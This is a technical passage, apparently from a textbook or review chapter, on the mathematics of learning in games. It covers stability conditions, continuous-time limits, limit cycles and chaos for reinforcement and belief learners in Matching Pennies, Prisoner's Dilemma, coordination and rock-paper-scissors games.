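In the Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 for temptation (defecting against a cooperator) and 2 for mutual cooperation, we saw that players with perfect memory keep cooperating only if δ is below 2/3, the threshold that Pangallo and colleagues report. The general condition follows from the map at α = 0, with κ above 0. Suppose both players almost always cooperate, and one of them defects with a small probability ε. One round multiplies ε by approximately

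exp(β̃[δ × temptation payoff − cooperation payoff]).

The probability of defecting shrinks if the bracket is negative. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable when

δ × temptation payoff < cooperation payoff.

With payoffs of 3 and 2, δ = 0.5 and β̃ = 1, each round multiplies ε by 0.61, so a 1% chance of defecting falls below 0.01% in ten rounds. At δ = 0.8, each round multiplies ε by 1.49, and cooperation breaks down.

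The same reasoning applies to every pure outcome of a two-action game. An outcome is stable if each player's payoff there exceeds δ times what the other action would have earned. When δ = 1, the stable outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria. Lower values allow other stable outcomes, and in one of Pangallo and colleagues' coordination games even the mismatched action pairs become stable once δ is below about a fifth.

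Mutual defection is also stable in this Prisoner's Dilemma, so the result depends on where the players begin. For two players who start alike, the boundary is where the credited payoffs of the two actions are equal.

| Weight on forgone payoffs δ | Starting cooperation needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 64% |
| 0.5 | above 84% |
| 0.6 | above 93% |
| 2/3 or more | cooperation never lasts |

In the deterministic map, two players who start at 50% end up defecting even if they ignore forgone payoffs completely (δ = 0), so a low δ preserves cooperation but does little to create it.

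Players can come to cooperate by chance. Macy and Flache (2002) simulated players who compare each payoff with a fixed aspiration level. A payoff above that level makes the player more likely to repeat the action, and a payoff below it makes the player less likely to. The players usually drift towards a mixture of cooperation and defection that satisfies neither of them, but sooner or later a lucky run of joint cooperation makes both nearly certain to cooperate. Macy and Flache called this stochastic collusion.

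How soon players lock in to cooperation depends on how fast they learn. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated the model with payoffs of 4 for temptation, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, and an aspiration level of 2. Players are drawn toward a mixture in which each cooperates 37% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.5, nearly all simulated pairs had locked in to cooperation after 512 rounds. With a learning rate of 1/16, they were still clustered around 37% after more than two million rounds. Laboratory sessions are too short for the slow learners' eventual cooperation to matter.

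EWA has no aspiration level, but the zero point of its payoffs plays a similar role when δ is below 1. Subtracting the aspiration level of 2 from each payoff in this game gives 2 for temptation, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection, and −2 for lone cooperation. By the rule above, mutual cooperation is then stable for δ below 0.5, and mutual defection only for δ above 0.5. When δ is low, mutual cooperation is therefore the only stable pure outcome, as in Macy and Flache's model. With the original payoffs, mutual defection is stable for every δ.

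Izquierdo and colleagues also let the players choose the wrong action by accident. With one mistake per thousand choices, occasional defections broke up long runs of cooperation, a risk that the deterministic map does not show. When learning was slower, the players usually took many rounds to return to cooperation.

People often learn to cooperate in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, but this is weak evidence that they underweight forgone payoffs. Izquierdo and colleagues cite work by Erev and Roth that instead explains the cooperation as learning about whole plans such as tit-for-tat. A player who expects defection to provoke retaliation can weigh every forgone payoff in full and still cooperate. Pangallo and colleagues accept that their result applies best to large populations whose members meet a new opponent each time, where such plans are hard to carry out.

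## Passing to continuous time

Play does not necessarily reach a rest point. Whether it does is easier to determine in continuous time, where the Galla-Farmer rule becomes the Sato-Crutchfield equations.

### Deriving the equations

Take the logarithm of the map, writing Z(t) for the sum in its denominator:

ln P_i(t + 1) = (1 − α) ln P_i(t) + βπ̄_i(t) − ln Z(t).

Move ln P_i(t) to the left and divide by β:

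[ln P_i(t + 1) − ln P_i(t)]/β = π̄_i(t) − (α/β) ln P_i(t) − [ln Z(t)]/β.

Now let α and β both go to 0 while their ratio T = α/β stays fixed. Each round then changes the strategies very little, and the left side becomes a rate of change if we measure time as τ = βt, so that one unit lasts 1/β rounds. The last term is the same for all of a player's actions, and its value follows from the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is

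dP_i/dτ = P_i[π̄_i − Σ_k P_k π̄_k] − T P_i[ln P_i − Σ_k P_k ln P_k].

Galla and Farmer take this route. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, instead assumed that players learn very slowly compared with how often they play, and gave each player a separate α and β. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) measures time in rounds, so β multiplies the first bracket and α the second.

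The ratio T is 1/s, where s = β/α is the effective sensitivity. For other values of κ, β̃ again replaces β. At κ = 0, β̃ = αβ goes to zero as α does. Players who average their payoffs therefore follow the continuous equations at any fixed β once their memory is long enough, while players who accumulate payoffs also need a small β.

### Payoff advantage and forgetting

The first bracket is the replicator dynamics. The second compares the logarithm of an action's probability with the average logarithm. It takes share from common actions and gives it to rare ones, which pulls the player towards uniform play. Both effects are easier to see in the odds between two actions:

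(d/dτ) ln(P_i/P_k) = π̄_i − π̄_k − T ln(P_i/P_k).

Suppose T = 0.2 and a player with two actions chooses one of them 90% of the time. Forgetting lowers that share at a rate of 0.04 per unit of time, and a payoff advantage of d raises it at a rate of 0.09d. The two effects balance at d = 0.44. Holding the share at 99.9% requires an advantage of 1.38.

In Matching Pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1, the payoff term carries the players around the centre and the memory term draws them in. Near the centre, one loop takes 2π/β rounds and multiplies their distance from the centre by exp(−2πT), which is 0.28 at T = 0.2. With α/β still 0.2, the stepwise map gives 0.29 at β = 0.01 and 0.40 at β = 0.1. At β = 1 and α = 0.2, the steps are so large that the map moves the players away from the centre, which the continuous equations cannot show.

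### Logit dynamics

The logit dynamics are a different set of equations with a similar purpose. Let L_i be the logit response to the current payoffs,

L_i = exp(sπ̄_i)/Σ_k exp(sπ̄_k).

Strategies then move towards it at a steady rate:

dP_i/dt = α(L_i − P_i).

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001), in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, use a rate of 1. The rate here is α, so that t is in rounds in both sets of equations. The strategies stop changing when P_i = L_i for every action, so the rest points are the logit equilibria at sensitivity s. The Sato-Crutchfield equations have these rest points too, plus the unstable ones where some actions have probability zero.

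Under the Sato-Crutchfield equations, players average their past payoffs and apply the logit formula to the result. Under the logit dynamics, they apply the formula to current payoffs and average the responses over time. Close to a rest point the formula is almost linear, so the order of these two steps makes no difference. If every action has a positive probability at the rest point, small deviations from it grow or shrink at the same rates under both dynamics, so the point is stable under both or under neither.

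Further away, the order can decide where play ends up. Take the previous section's coordination game, which pays 6 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B. Let α = 0.02 and β = 0.1, so s = 5 and there are stable rest points near (A, A) and near (B, B). Row initially chooses A half the time. Column previously played a game that strongly favoured B, and initially chooses A one time in a million.

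| | Row's share of A after 10 rounds | Column's share of A after 10 rounds | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit dynamics | 46% | 18% | both choose A almost always |
| Sato-Crutchfield equations | 29% | 0.006% | both choose A 0.9% of the time |

Since Row chooses A more than one time in seven, Column does better with A. Under the logit dynamics, Column's share of A starts rising at once, at a speed that does not depend on how rare A has been. Under the Sato-Crutchfield equations, Column's attraction to B is much higher than its attraction to A, and this gap must close before Column switches. By round 22 Row has almost stopped choosing A, and Column no longer has a reason to switch.

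An EWA player with δ = 1 follows both sets of equations. As we saw, such a player behaves like a belief learner, whose forecast of the opponent moves a fraction α of the way towards the opponent's choice probabilities each round. Those probabilities are a logit response to a forecast, so when the steps are small, the forecasts follow the logit dynamics while the choices follow the Sato-Crutchfield equations. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that if the beliefs converge, the choice probabilities do too.

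The Sato-Crutchfield equations and the logit dynamics can differ in stability when there is no memory loss. At α = 0 the Sato-Crutchfield equations become the replicator dynamics, while the logit dynamics at unlimited sensitivity become best-response dynamics, the continuous counterpart of fictitious play. Pangallo and colleagues recall that in Matching Pennies the replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium forever, while fictitious play converges to it.

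### When choice is proportional to scores

The simple reinforcement rule that chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated scores, without the logit formula, leads to a different limit. Let G be the sum of a player's scores. When G is large, the average change in P_i over one round is approximately

P_i[π̄_i − Σ_k P_k π̄_k]/G.

This is the replicator term without any pull towards uniform play. β does not appear, and the steps shrink as the total score G grows. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 3 and 1, if Row plays each side half the time and Column shows Heads 60% of the time, Row's probability of Heads rises by about 0.01 per round when G = 10 and by 0.0005 when G = 200.

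The long-run prediction changes too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma whose logit equilibrium at s = 1 has 87% defection, the replicator dynamics converge to 100% defection.

An older rule, the Cross model, keeps no scores. If a player takes an action and earns π, a number between 0 and 1, the action's probability moves a fraction π of the way to 1. The average change in each probability is exactly the replicator term. Sato and colleagues cite Börgers and Sarin (1997) for the proof that this kind of reinforcement learning becomes the replicator equations as the steps shrink. But the steps of the Cross model do not shrink over time, so the average can be a poor guide to individual players. Suppose one action always earns 0.6 and the other 0.9, and a player is equally likely to choose either. On average the probability of the worse action falls by 0.075, but half the time the player takes it and its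 probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.8. A few such rounds can leave the player stuck on the worse action. Ianni writes in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement* that the Cross model does not guarantee that players learn to play a strict Nash equilibrium, one in which every player would lose by switching. Ianni gives conditions under which the rule with cumulative scores reaches one with probability 1.

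Reinforcement learning becomes similar to stochastic fictitious play if reinforcement learners also experiment. Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, showed that the average motion of such learners and that of stochastic fictitious play can both be written as the replicator dynamics plus a perturbation, though the perturbations differ. If a mixed equilibrium is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play, it is also locally stable under perturbed reinforcement learning, but the result does not establish the converse. The main difference that data could reveal is that stochastic fictitious play learns faster.

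The limit also depends on how the scores of unplayed actions are updated. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos, 2013) compares Q-learning with and without a correction that scales up the updates of rarely chosen actions. With the correction, the scores follow the same equations as in the Galla-Farmer limit. Without it, each score adjusts at a speed proportional to how often the player takes the action, so a rarely chosen action can keep an outdated score for a long time.

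### Games in which play settles

Most convergence proofs use a quantity that rises along every path until play comes to rest. This rules out cycles, because the quantity would have to fall for play to return to an earlier state.

In a potential game, a single function U records what any player gains or loses by switching actions. The coordination game above is an example, with U equal to the payoff the players share. Coucheney and colleagues prove that under the Sato-Crutchfield equations the quantity

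U − T Σ P ln P

keeps rising, where the sum runs over all actions of all players. The second part is largest when everyone plays uniformly, so play climbs a compromise between high payoffs and even mixing. If all actions start with positive probability, play converges to a logit equilibrium for any T above 0. Which one it reaches can depend on the start. In their two-action example there is a single stable equilibrium when T is above about 0.935. Below that it becomes unstable and two stable ones appear, which approach the game's two pure Nash equilibria as T falls to 0.

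Zero-sum games have no such common interest, but their logit equilibrium is unique at any positive T. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* proves that players who follow these equations converge to it, and the proof extends to networks of zero-sum games with many players.

Hofbauer and Sandholm cover both classes for the logit dynamics and add two more. The first is games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, a mixture of all the actions that does better than any nearby mixture adopted by a few players. The second is supermodular games, where each player gains more from a higher action when opponents also choose higher ones, as is often true of price competition between firms. For zero-sum games, they show that the amount players could still gain by moving to their logit response, after subtracting a penalty for choosing precisely, shrinks to zero.

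| Game class | Sato-Crutchfield equations, T above 0 | Logit dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | one equilibrium, which attracts every interior start | one equilibrium, which attracts every start |
| Interior evolutionarily stable strategy | | one equilibrium, which attracts every start |
| Potential | every interior start leads to a logit equilibrium | every path approaches a connected set of equilibria |
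| Supermodular | | almost every start leads to an equilibrium |

Hofbauer and Sandholm also show that these results carry over to stochastic fictitious play, where players respond to their opponents' actual, random moves. In zero-sum games, for example, beliefs converge with probability 1. The proof relies on each new round counting for less than the one before, as happens when α = κ = 0. With a fixed α above 0, the random moves keep disturbing play, which at best stays near the equilibrium.

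Games outside these classes have weaker guarantees. Coucheney and colleagues prove that, at any T above 0, a stable rest point must be a logit equilibrium, and that the logit equilibria that approach a strict Nash equilibrium are stable once T is small enough. They also show that any region of starting points shrinks in volume, measured in log-odds, at a rate of T times the number of free probabilities, which is 4 for two players with three actions each. At T = 0 volumes stay constant, so a mixed equilibrium cannot attract all nearby starting points. Shrinking volumes do not guarantee convergence, because a region can shrink onto a closed loop or a chaotic set.

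Much of the recent work comes from computer science, where the equations describe Q-learning agents. Coucheney and colleagues note that Tuyls and co-authors independently obtained a version for two-player games. Leonardos and Piliouras proved convergence in weighted potential games, where each player's gain may be a different multiple of the common one. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended such results to networks of large populations. Its agents choose by the logit formula, based on their average regret for each action. The regret is how much more the action would have earned than the strategy in use. Agents who start with different regrets become alike over time, and the population then behaves much like Q-learners. The paper proves convergence to a unique quantal response equilibrium in weighted zero-sum networks, and to a connected set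 of such equilibria in weighted potential networks.

The agents in that model differ only in their starting values. They share one sensitivity, and each averages over all past rounds, so the starting values matter less over time. The result therefore doesn't apply to the players in the estimation studies, whose learning parameters seem to differ permanently.

All of these guarantees for the continuous equations assume small steps. Potential games are the safest class in continuous time, but Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) prove in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* that the stepwise rule loses stability even in a simple potential game when the intensity of choice is high enough.

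### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Learning can be unpredictable even in continuous time. Sato and colleagues found chaos in rock-paper-scissors using these equations without memory loss (T = 0). In their game, a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the two players' payoffs for a tie sum to zero. The game is therefore zero-sum, and its only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play each action a third of the time.

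The second player always started with rock at 50% and the other two actions at 25% each. The first player started with rock at 50%, paper at k% and scissors at (50 − k)%, with k running from 1 to 25. To test for chaos, Sato and colleagues computed Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly the gap between neighbouring paths grows. An exponent of 0.05 means the gap grows by 5% per unit of time, compounded continuously. They list the exponents for the first five starting points, and the table gives the largest for each.

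| Payoff for a tie | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.25 | 0.0490 | 0.0353 | 0.0166 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.0616 | 0.0350 | 0.0281 | 0.0121 | 0.0002 |

The true exponents in the first row are all zero, so its entries show the size of the numerical error. The chaotic cases exceed that error by a factor of at least eight. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that a modeller cannot tell from the starting point which kind will follow.

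Average play is still predictable. On every path, each player's average payoff equals the equilibrium payoff, although payoffs vary more along the way than at the equilibrium. Sato and Crutchfield add that the average strategies equal the equilibrium strategies as long as the path stays away from the edges.

The chaos is also slow. At the largest exponent, a gap of one in a million takes about 190 units of time to grow to a tenth. At β = 0.1 that is 1,900 rounds, far more than in laboratory experiments. The gap takes 11 units of time to double, so an opponent who can observe strategies can still forecast the near future. This weakens an argument that Sato and colleagues base on their result. They suggest that regular learning invites exploitation because an opponent can extrapolate it, and conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the Nash equilibrium or in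 chaos.

In the zero-sum game, even slight forgetting removes the chaos. The convergence theorem applies at any T above 0, so both players end up choosing each action a third of the time. At T = 0, the stepwise rule doesn't follow the chaotic paths for long, because its steps carry the players outwards. Chaos of this kind therefore needs perfect memory and vanishingly small steps, which real learners don't have.

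Chaos can persist when players forget if the game is not zero-sum. Sato and Crutchfield set α = 0.01 for both players and gave the first player 0.5 for a tie. When a tie gave the second player 0.025, play settled into a limit cycle. When it gave the second player −0.365, play became chaotic, and this time the chaos attracted nearby paths. They then varied the second player's tie payoff from −1 to 1 and found a positive largest Lyapunov exponent over a significant part of the range.

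The equations give an estimate of how far the game must depart from zero-sum before the centre becomes unstable. Near the centre, forgetting draws play in at a rate of T, while tie payoffs that add up to e push it out at a rate of about |e|/6, so the threshold for |e| is about 6T. If β = 1 in Sato and Crutchfield's simulations, T is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.06, well below the 0.135 of their chaotic example. If T is instead 0.03, the ratio of α to β that Galla and Farmer take from pooled experimental data, the threshold would be 0.18, or nearly a fifth of the payoff for a win.

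## Testing stability in two-action games

When two players with two actions each follow the continuous-time equations and forget at least a little, play always settles at a rest point. Under the stepwise Galla-Farmer rule, play may never settle, because a large step can carry the players past the rest point. A short calculation using the payoffs, the learning parameters and the position of the rest point shows whether play settles under this rule.

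### The calculation

Pangallo and colleagues begin by changing coordinates. Let u be half the log-odds of Row's first action and v half the log-odds of Column's. The rule becomes

u(t + 1) = (1 − α) u(t) + β̃[A tanh v(t) + B]

v(t + 1) = (1 − α) v(t) + β̃[C tanh u(t) + D],

where β̃ is the intensity of choice adjusted for κ, which equals β when κ = 1. The first square bracket is half of what Row gains by choosing the first action over the second. Writing R(i, j) for Row's payoff when Row plays i and Column plays j,

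A = [R(1,1) + R(2,2) − R(1,2) − R(2,1)]/4

B = [R(1,1) + R(1,2) − R(2,1) − R(2,2)]/4.

B measures how much better Row's first action is on average, and A measures how much that advantage depends on what Column does. C and D are the same quantities for Column, with Column's own action listed first.

The next step is to calculate how a small deviation from the rest point changes in one round, using the Jacobian matrix. Each entry of the matrix is the change in one coordinate next round per unit of change in one coordinate now.

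| | Per unit of u(t) | Per unit of v(t) |
|---|---|---|
| **u(t + 1)** | 1 − α | β̃A/cosh²v |
| **v(t + 1)** | β̃C/cosh²u | 1 − α |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the factors by which each round stretches or shrinks deviations. If an eigenvalue is complex, the deviation also rotates, and the eigenvalue's absolute value is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks. If every eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle, meaning its absolute value is below 1, deviations die out and the rest point is stable.

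Since 1/cosh²u = 4x(1 − x), where x is the probability of Row's first action and y that of Column's, one number sums up the pull of the payoffs:

g = 4β̃√[|AC| x(1 − x) y(1 − y)].

The eigenvalues are 1 − α ± g if A and C have the same sign, and 1 − α ± ig if they have opposite signs. This gives two conditions for stability:

- if AC > 0, g must be below α
- if AC < 0, g² must be below 2α − α²

In continuous time, the eigenvalues per round are −α ± g when AC > 0 and −α ± ig when AC < 0, and stability requires negative real parts. For AC > 0, this is the same condition as before, so step size does not affect stability. For AC < 0, the rest point is stable whenever α is positive. Discrete steps can therefore destabilise a rest point only when one player's incentives favour matching and the other's favour mismatching.

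### Matching Pennies

With payoffs of +1 and −1, A = 1, C = −1 and B = D = 0. The rest point is x = y = 1/2, so g = β̃. At κ = 1 the eigenvalues are 1 − α ± iβ, and the mixed equilibrium is stable only if

β ≤ √(2α − α²).

If a win or loss is worth c instead of 1, cβ replaces β.

Suppose that we hold the ratio m = α/β fixed, which also fixes the continuous-time limit. Substituting α = mβ turns the condition into

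β ≤ 2m/(1 + m²).

The ratio alone therefore doesn't determine stability. The table compares two pairs of players with m = 0.2, for whom the largest stable β is 0.385.

| | α = 0.1, β = 0.5 | α = 0.01, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre after one round | × 1.030 | × 0.991 |
| Rounds per loop near the centre | 12 | 125 |
| Distance from the centre after one loop | × 1.43 | × 0.34 |
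| Outcome | cycles | settles |

Under the continuous equations, each loop would multiply the distance by 0.28 for both pairs. The second pair come close to that, but the first pair move outwards until they reach a loop of about 14 rounds, in which each player's probability of Heads swings between roughly 17% and 83%. The loop stops growing there because tanh flattens out, so a player who already leans strongly to one side adds little to the other's incentive by leaning further.

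For these payoffs at κ = 1, players always settle if α is at least β, and they never settle at the centre if β is above 1. At m = 0.03, Galla and Farmer's pooled estimate, β would have to be below 0.06 for players to settle.

Pangallo and colleagues find in simulations that the loop starts at zero size when β crosses the threshold and then grows smoothly, a change called a supercritical Neimark-Sacker bifurcation. They leave out the long proof. A small error in β near the threshold therefore produces only a small error in a modeller's prediction, because a tiny loop around the equilibrium stays close to it.

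Players may also have different parameters. The condition for Matching Pennies is then

(1 − α_R)(1 − α_C) + β_R β_C ≤ 1,

with subscripts for Row and Column. If both have α = 0.1, the product of their intensities must be at most 0.19. A Row player with β = 0.8 would cycle against an equal but settles against a Column player with β = 0.2. Stability doesn't even require both players to forget. If Column never forgets and Row has α = 0.1, the product must be at most 0.1. In other zero-sum games this is less safe. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* proves convergence only when every player forgets, and notes that a player who doesn't may end up on the boundary, with some actions abandoned.

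If neither player forgets, the threshold is zero, which is why the players in the first section's example drifted outwards. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) proves more generally that, in networks of zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, a measure of the distance from equilibrium never falls and the strategies come arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often.

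In continuous time, the test for Matching Pennies also holds far from the centre. As we saw, forgetting shrinks every region of starting points, measured in log-odds, but a closed loop would enclose an area that the equations leave unchanged. Kianercy and Galstyan therefore conclude that two-action games cannot have limit cycles in continuous time, and that a single rest point attracts every interior start. They believe that an earlier study reporting limit cycles mistook slow convergence for cycling. The two are easy to confuse, since at α/β = 0.01 three full loops bring the players only 17% closer to the centre.

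### Longer memory can help or hurt

For other values of κ, β̃ = β[1 − (1 − α)(1 − κ)] replaces β in the condition for Matching Pennies. When κ = 0, the condition becomes β ≤ √(2/α − 1). The table gives the largest β at which the equilibrium is stable.

| Memory loss α | κ = 0 (averaged) | κ = 0.25 | κ = 1 (accumulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.11 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 4.36 | 1.34 | 0.44 |
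| 0.25 | 2.65 | 1.51 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Longer memory makes play less stable when payoffs accumulate and more stable when players average them. In each round, forgetting reduces the squared distance from the centre by a share 2α − α². The new payoffs push the players at right angles to the line from the centre, which increases the squared distance by a share β̃². Play moves away from the centre when the second share is larger than the first. If players forget half as much, the first share falls by about half. Under accumulation the second share stays the same, so it exceeds the first more easily. Under averaging β̃ = αβ, so the second share falls to a quarter.

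For values of κ in between, the effect of memory changes direction at α = κ. With q = 1 − α as the share of the old attraction kept and r = 1 − κ, the square of the largest stable β is (1 − q²)/(1 − qr)². Its derivative with respect to q has the same sign as r − q, so longer memory raises the largest stable β while α is above κ and lowers it once α is below κ. With κ = 0.25 and β = 1.4, players settle at α = 0.25 but cycle at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.5.

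Older learning rules fit this pattern. Fictitious play, which averages payoffs, converges in Matching Pennies, but Stahl showed in 1988 that the version with fading memory does not converge in games of this kind. The replicator dynamics, which accumulate payoffs, converge only with fading memory. Fictitious players have unlimited β, so they need perfect memory to converge, because the threshold in the κ = 0 column is finite for every positive α and grows without bound as α goes to zero.

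*Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) shows a similar effect in a many-player game, where learning is stable at a memory loss of 0.2 and chaotic at 0.05.

An estimate of β is therefore useless for this test without the κ estimated alongside it. For example, players with α = 0.1 and β = 3.3 settle if κ = 0 and cycle if κ = 0.25 or more. The ratio β/N, however, can be estimated from choices after the opening rounds. It equals β̃, so it can be compared directly with √(2α − α²).

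Stability also does not determine how quickly players converge. At κ = 0 and β = 3.3, players with α = 0.1 halve their distance from the centre every 16 rounds. Players with α = 0.01 are much further inside the stable region, but they take 73 rounds to halve that distance, which is longer than many experiments last.

### Four classes of game

The signs and sizes of A, B, C and D divide all two-action games, apart from borderline cases, into four classes. If |B| is greater than |A|, one of Row's actions is better whatever Column does, and the same goes for Column if |D| is greater than |C|. The taxonomy of Pangallo and colleagues for δ = 1 and α above 0 looks like this:

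| Class | Payoffs | Rest points with both actions in use | Long-run play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | \|A\| > \|B\|, \|C\| > \|D\|, A and C positive | one or three | settles |
| Anticoordination | \|A\| > \|B\|, \|C\| > \|D\|, A and C negative | one or three | settles |
| Dominance-solvable | \|B\| > \|A\| or \|D\| > \|C\| | one, if the players have the same parameters | settles, with rare exceptions |
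| Cyclic | \|A\| > \|B\|, \|C\| > \|D\|, A and C of opposite sign | one | settles if the steps are small, otherwise cycles or chaos |

If payoffs are independent random draws, three quarters of games are dominance-solvable and one eighth are cyclic. A third of random zero-sum games are cyclic. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017), Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs and found that dominance-solvable games were the most common type at every value.

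In coordination games AC is positive, so the condition is g < α. Dividing both sides by α leaves only the effective sensitivity s:

4s√[AC x(1 − x) y(1 − y)] < 1.

In the game that pays both players 6 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, the coefficients A and C are both 1.75. At s = 5 the game has three rest points, where each player chooses action A with probability 0.009, 0.068 or nearly 1. The left side of the condition is 0.31, 2.2 and almost 0 at these points, so the outer two are stable and the middle one is not. Kianercy and Galstyan show that the middle point is always unstable in symmetric games.

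When players average payoffs, s doesn't depend on memory loss, so in these games the stability of the rest points doesn't either.

Anticoordination games, such as Chicken, reward players for choosing different actions. Relabelling one player's actions turns them into coordination games, so the same test applies. The two classes behave differently only when the comparison is restricted to games that are symmetric between the players. Suppose that action A earns 6 against B, B earns 1 against A, and both players earn 0 when their actions match. At s = 1 this game has three rest points, two of them stable. In each stable one, one player chooses A about 98% of the time and the other chooses B about 70% of the time. The coordination game in which both players earn 6 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B has only one rest point at s = 1, close to the outcome that both prefer. In the anticoordination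 game neither pure equilibrium is better for both players, and neither stable rest point disappears before the other.

Play can also fail to settle when the test finds stable rest points, because the test covers only small deviations. In a coordination game that pays 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, with α = 0.2 and β = 10, both outer rest points are stable. But if Row starts at 99% on the first action and Column at 1%, they swap favoured actions every round forever. Pangallo and colleagues set this alternation aside as an artefact of leaving out chance.

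The Prisoner's Dilemma is dominance-solvable. In the version where the temptation payoff is 3 and the mutual-cooperation payoff is 2, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so A = C = 0. Each player approaches the rest point at the rate α.

The exceptions in the table arise when one action is barely dominant. Suppose that Up beats Down by 40.2 against Left and by 0.2 against Right, and that Column gains 20 by choosing Right against Up or Left against Down. The only Nash equilibrium is Up and Right. With α = β = 1, the rest point has Row playing Up 62% of the time and Column playing Left 0.7% of the time. At this point g = 1.67, so a small deviation grows by 67% each round. Pangallo and colleagues don't meet this case because they work mainly with games in which the two players' coefficients are equal or exactly opposite, and in those games the rest point passes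 the test whenever the game is dominance-solvable. For other payoffs, the test is worth running even when one action dominates.

### Where simulations show cycles and chaos

In cyclic games with unstable rest points, the test rules out settling but does not reveal what happens instead. Pangallo and colleagues simulated several cases. In a version of Matching Pennies with A = 2, C = −2 and B = D = 0:

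- at α = 0.7 and β = 1, players switch often and abruptly
- at α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, their strategies oscillate smoothly
- at α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, they stay with one action for long stretches and then switch quickly

The threshold for β in this game is half of √(2α − α²), which is 0.48 in the first case and 0.07 in the other two, so all three fail the test.

Clear chaos appears when the game is lopsided as well as cyclic. In the main example, Column wins 11.8 from Row if both choose the first action and 1.8 if both choose the second. Otherwise, both get 0. This gives A = −3.4, B = −2.5, C = 3.4 and D = 2.5. In the Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the first action 13% of the time.

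| α | β | Simulated play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | settles |
| 0.2 | 1 | chaotic |
| 0.7 | up to about 0.5 | settles |
| 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 | never repeats, but neighbouring paths hardly separate |
| 0.7 | above 0.8 | alternates between ranges of chaos and of limit cycles |

The last three rows come from the 2017 preprint, which also varied α at β = 1 and again found limit cycles alternating with chaos. The calculation agrees with the simulations. For α = 0.7, g² reaches 2α − α² at β ≈ 0.54. At the rest point for that β, Row chooses the first action about 8% of the time and Column about 37%.

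Pangallo and colleagues also computed the largest Lyapunov exponent over a range of values of A and B. Chaos was more common when B was not zero and payoffs were large. When B exceeded A, the games were dominance-solvable and the exponent was always negative.

The lopsided game is zero-sum, so under the continuous-time equations its players' strategies would settle down at any positive α. The chaos comes entirely from the size of the steps. At β = 1, a single round can change a player's log-odds by 11.8, enough to raise an action's probability from 0.3% to 99.7%. Before predicting chaos in a game this small, a modeller should ask whether learners plausibly move that far in one update. People rarely reverse themselves so completely after one round, so for them the smooth cycles at low α and β are the more believable prediction.

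### Learners that the test does not cover

The change of coordinates works only if δ = 1. When players discount forgone payoffs, a cyclic game can have stable rest points that are not Nash equilibria. For example, suppose Matching Pennies pays 3 for a win and 1 for a loss, and the players have perfect memory and κ above 0. By the rule in the section on rest points, all four pure outcomes are stable when δ is below 1/3, because the loser receives 1 and credits the other action with only 3δ. In one of the cyclic games of Pangallo and colleagues, players get stuck in this way when δ is below 0.25. In another, a series of different rest points become stable as δ rises, none of them the Nash equilibrium, and above δ = 0.82 no rest point is stable.

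Testing stability for Q-learners who update only the action they take requires a larger Jacobian. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) point out in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* that the usual two-coordinate equations assume every value changes in every round. Those equations describe agents who play in large batches between updates, and they work well for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds but not for much smaller ones. When an agent updates after every round, the value of an action it hasn't taken recently can be out of date, so each action's value needs its own coordinate. Two players with two actions each therefore need four coordinates.

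The extra coordinates change the result even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the algorithm that Goll and colleagues study, each agent adds a fraction of its highest current value to its payoff because the game will probably continue. This fraction, the discount factor, cancels out of the two-coordinate equations. In the four-coordinate version, raising the discount factor makes the only rest point lose stability through a Neimark-Sacker bifurcation, and the agents then cycle around that point. Under other settings, the agents cooperate for so long that they seem to have learned to, but the cooperation is temporary and the rest point lies elsewhere.

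The continuous-time guarantee can also fail when there are more coordinates. In a game that moves between two states, each with its own version of Matching Pennies, each player has a separate probability of Heads for each state. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) shows that learning in this game is chaotic without exploration. Exploration, like memory loss, pulls strategies towards even mixing, and when it was included, paths from ten starting points all spiralled in to the mixed equilibrium.

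With three actions, play can cycle or become chaotic in continuous time even when players forget, as we saw in rock-paper-scissors. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* (Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield, 2005) shows that as one player forgets less, the time the cycle takes to repeat doubles again and again until play becomes chaotic.

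## Large populations choosing between two routes

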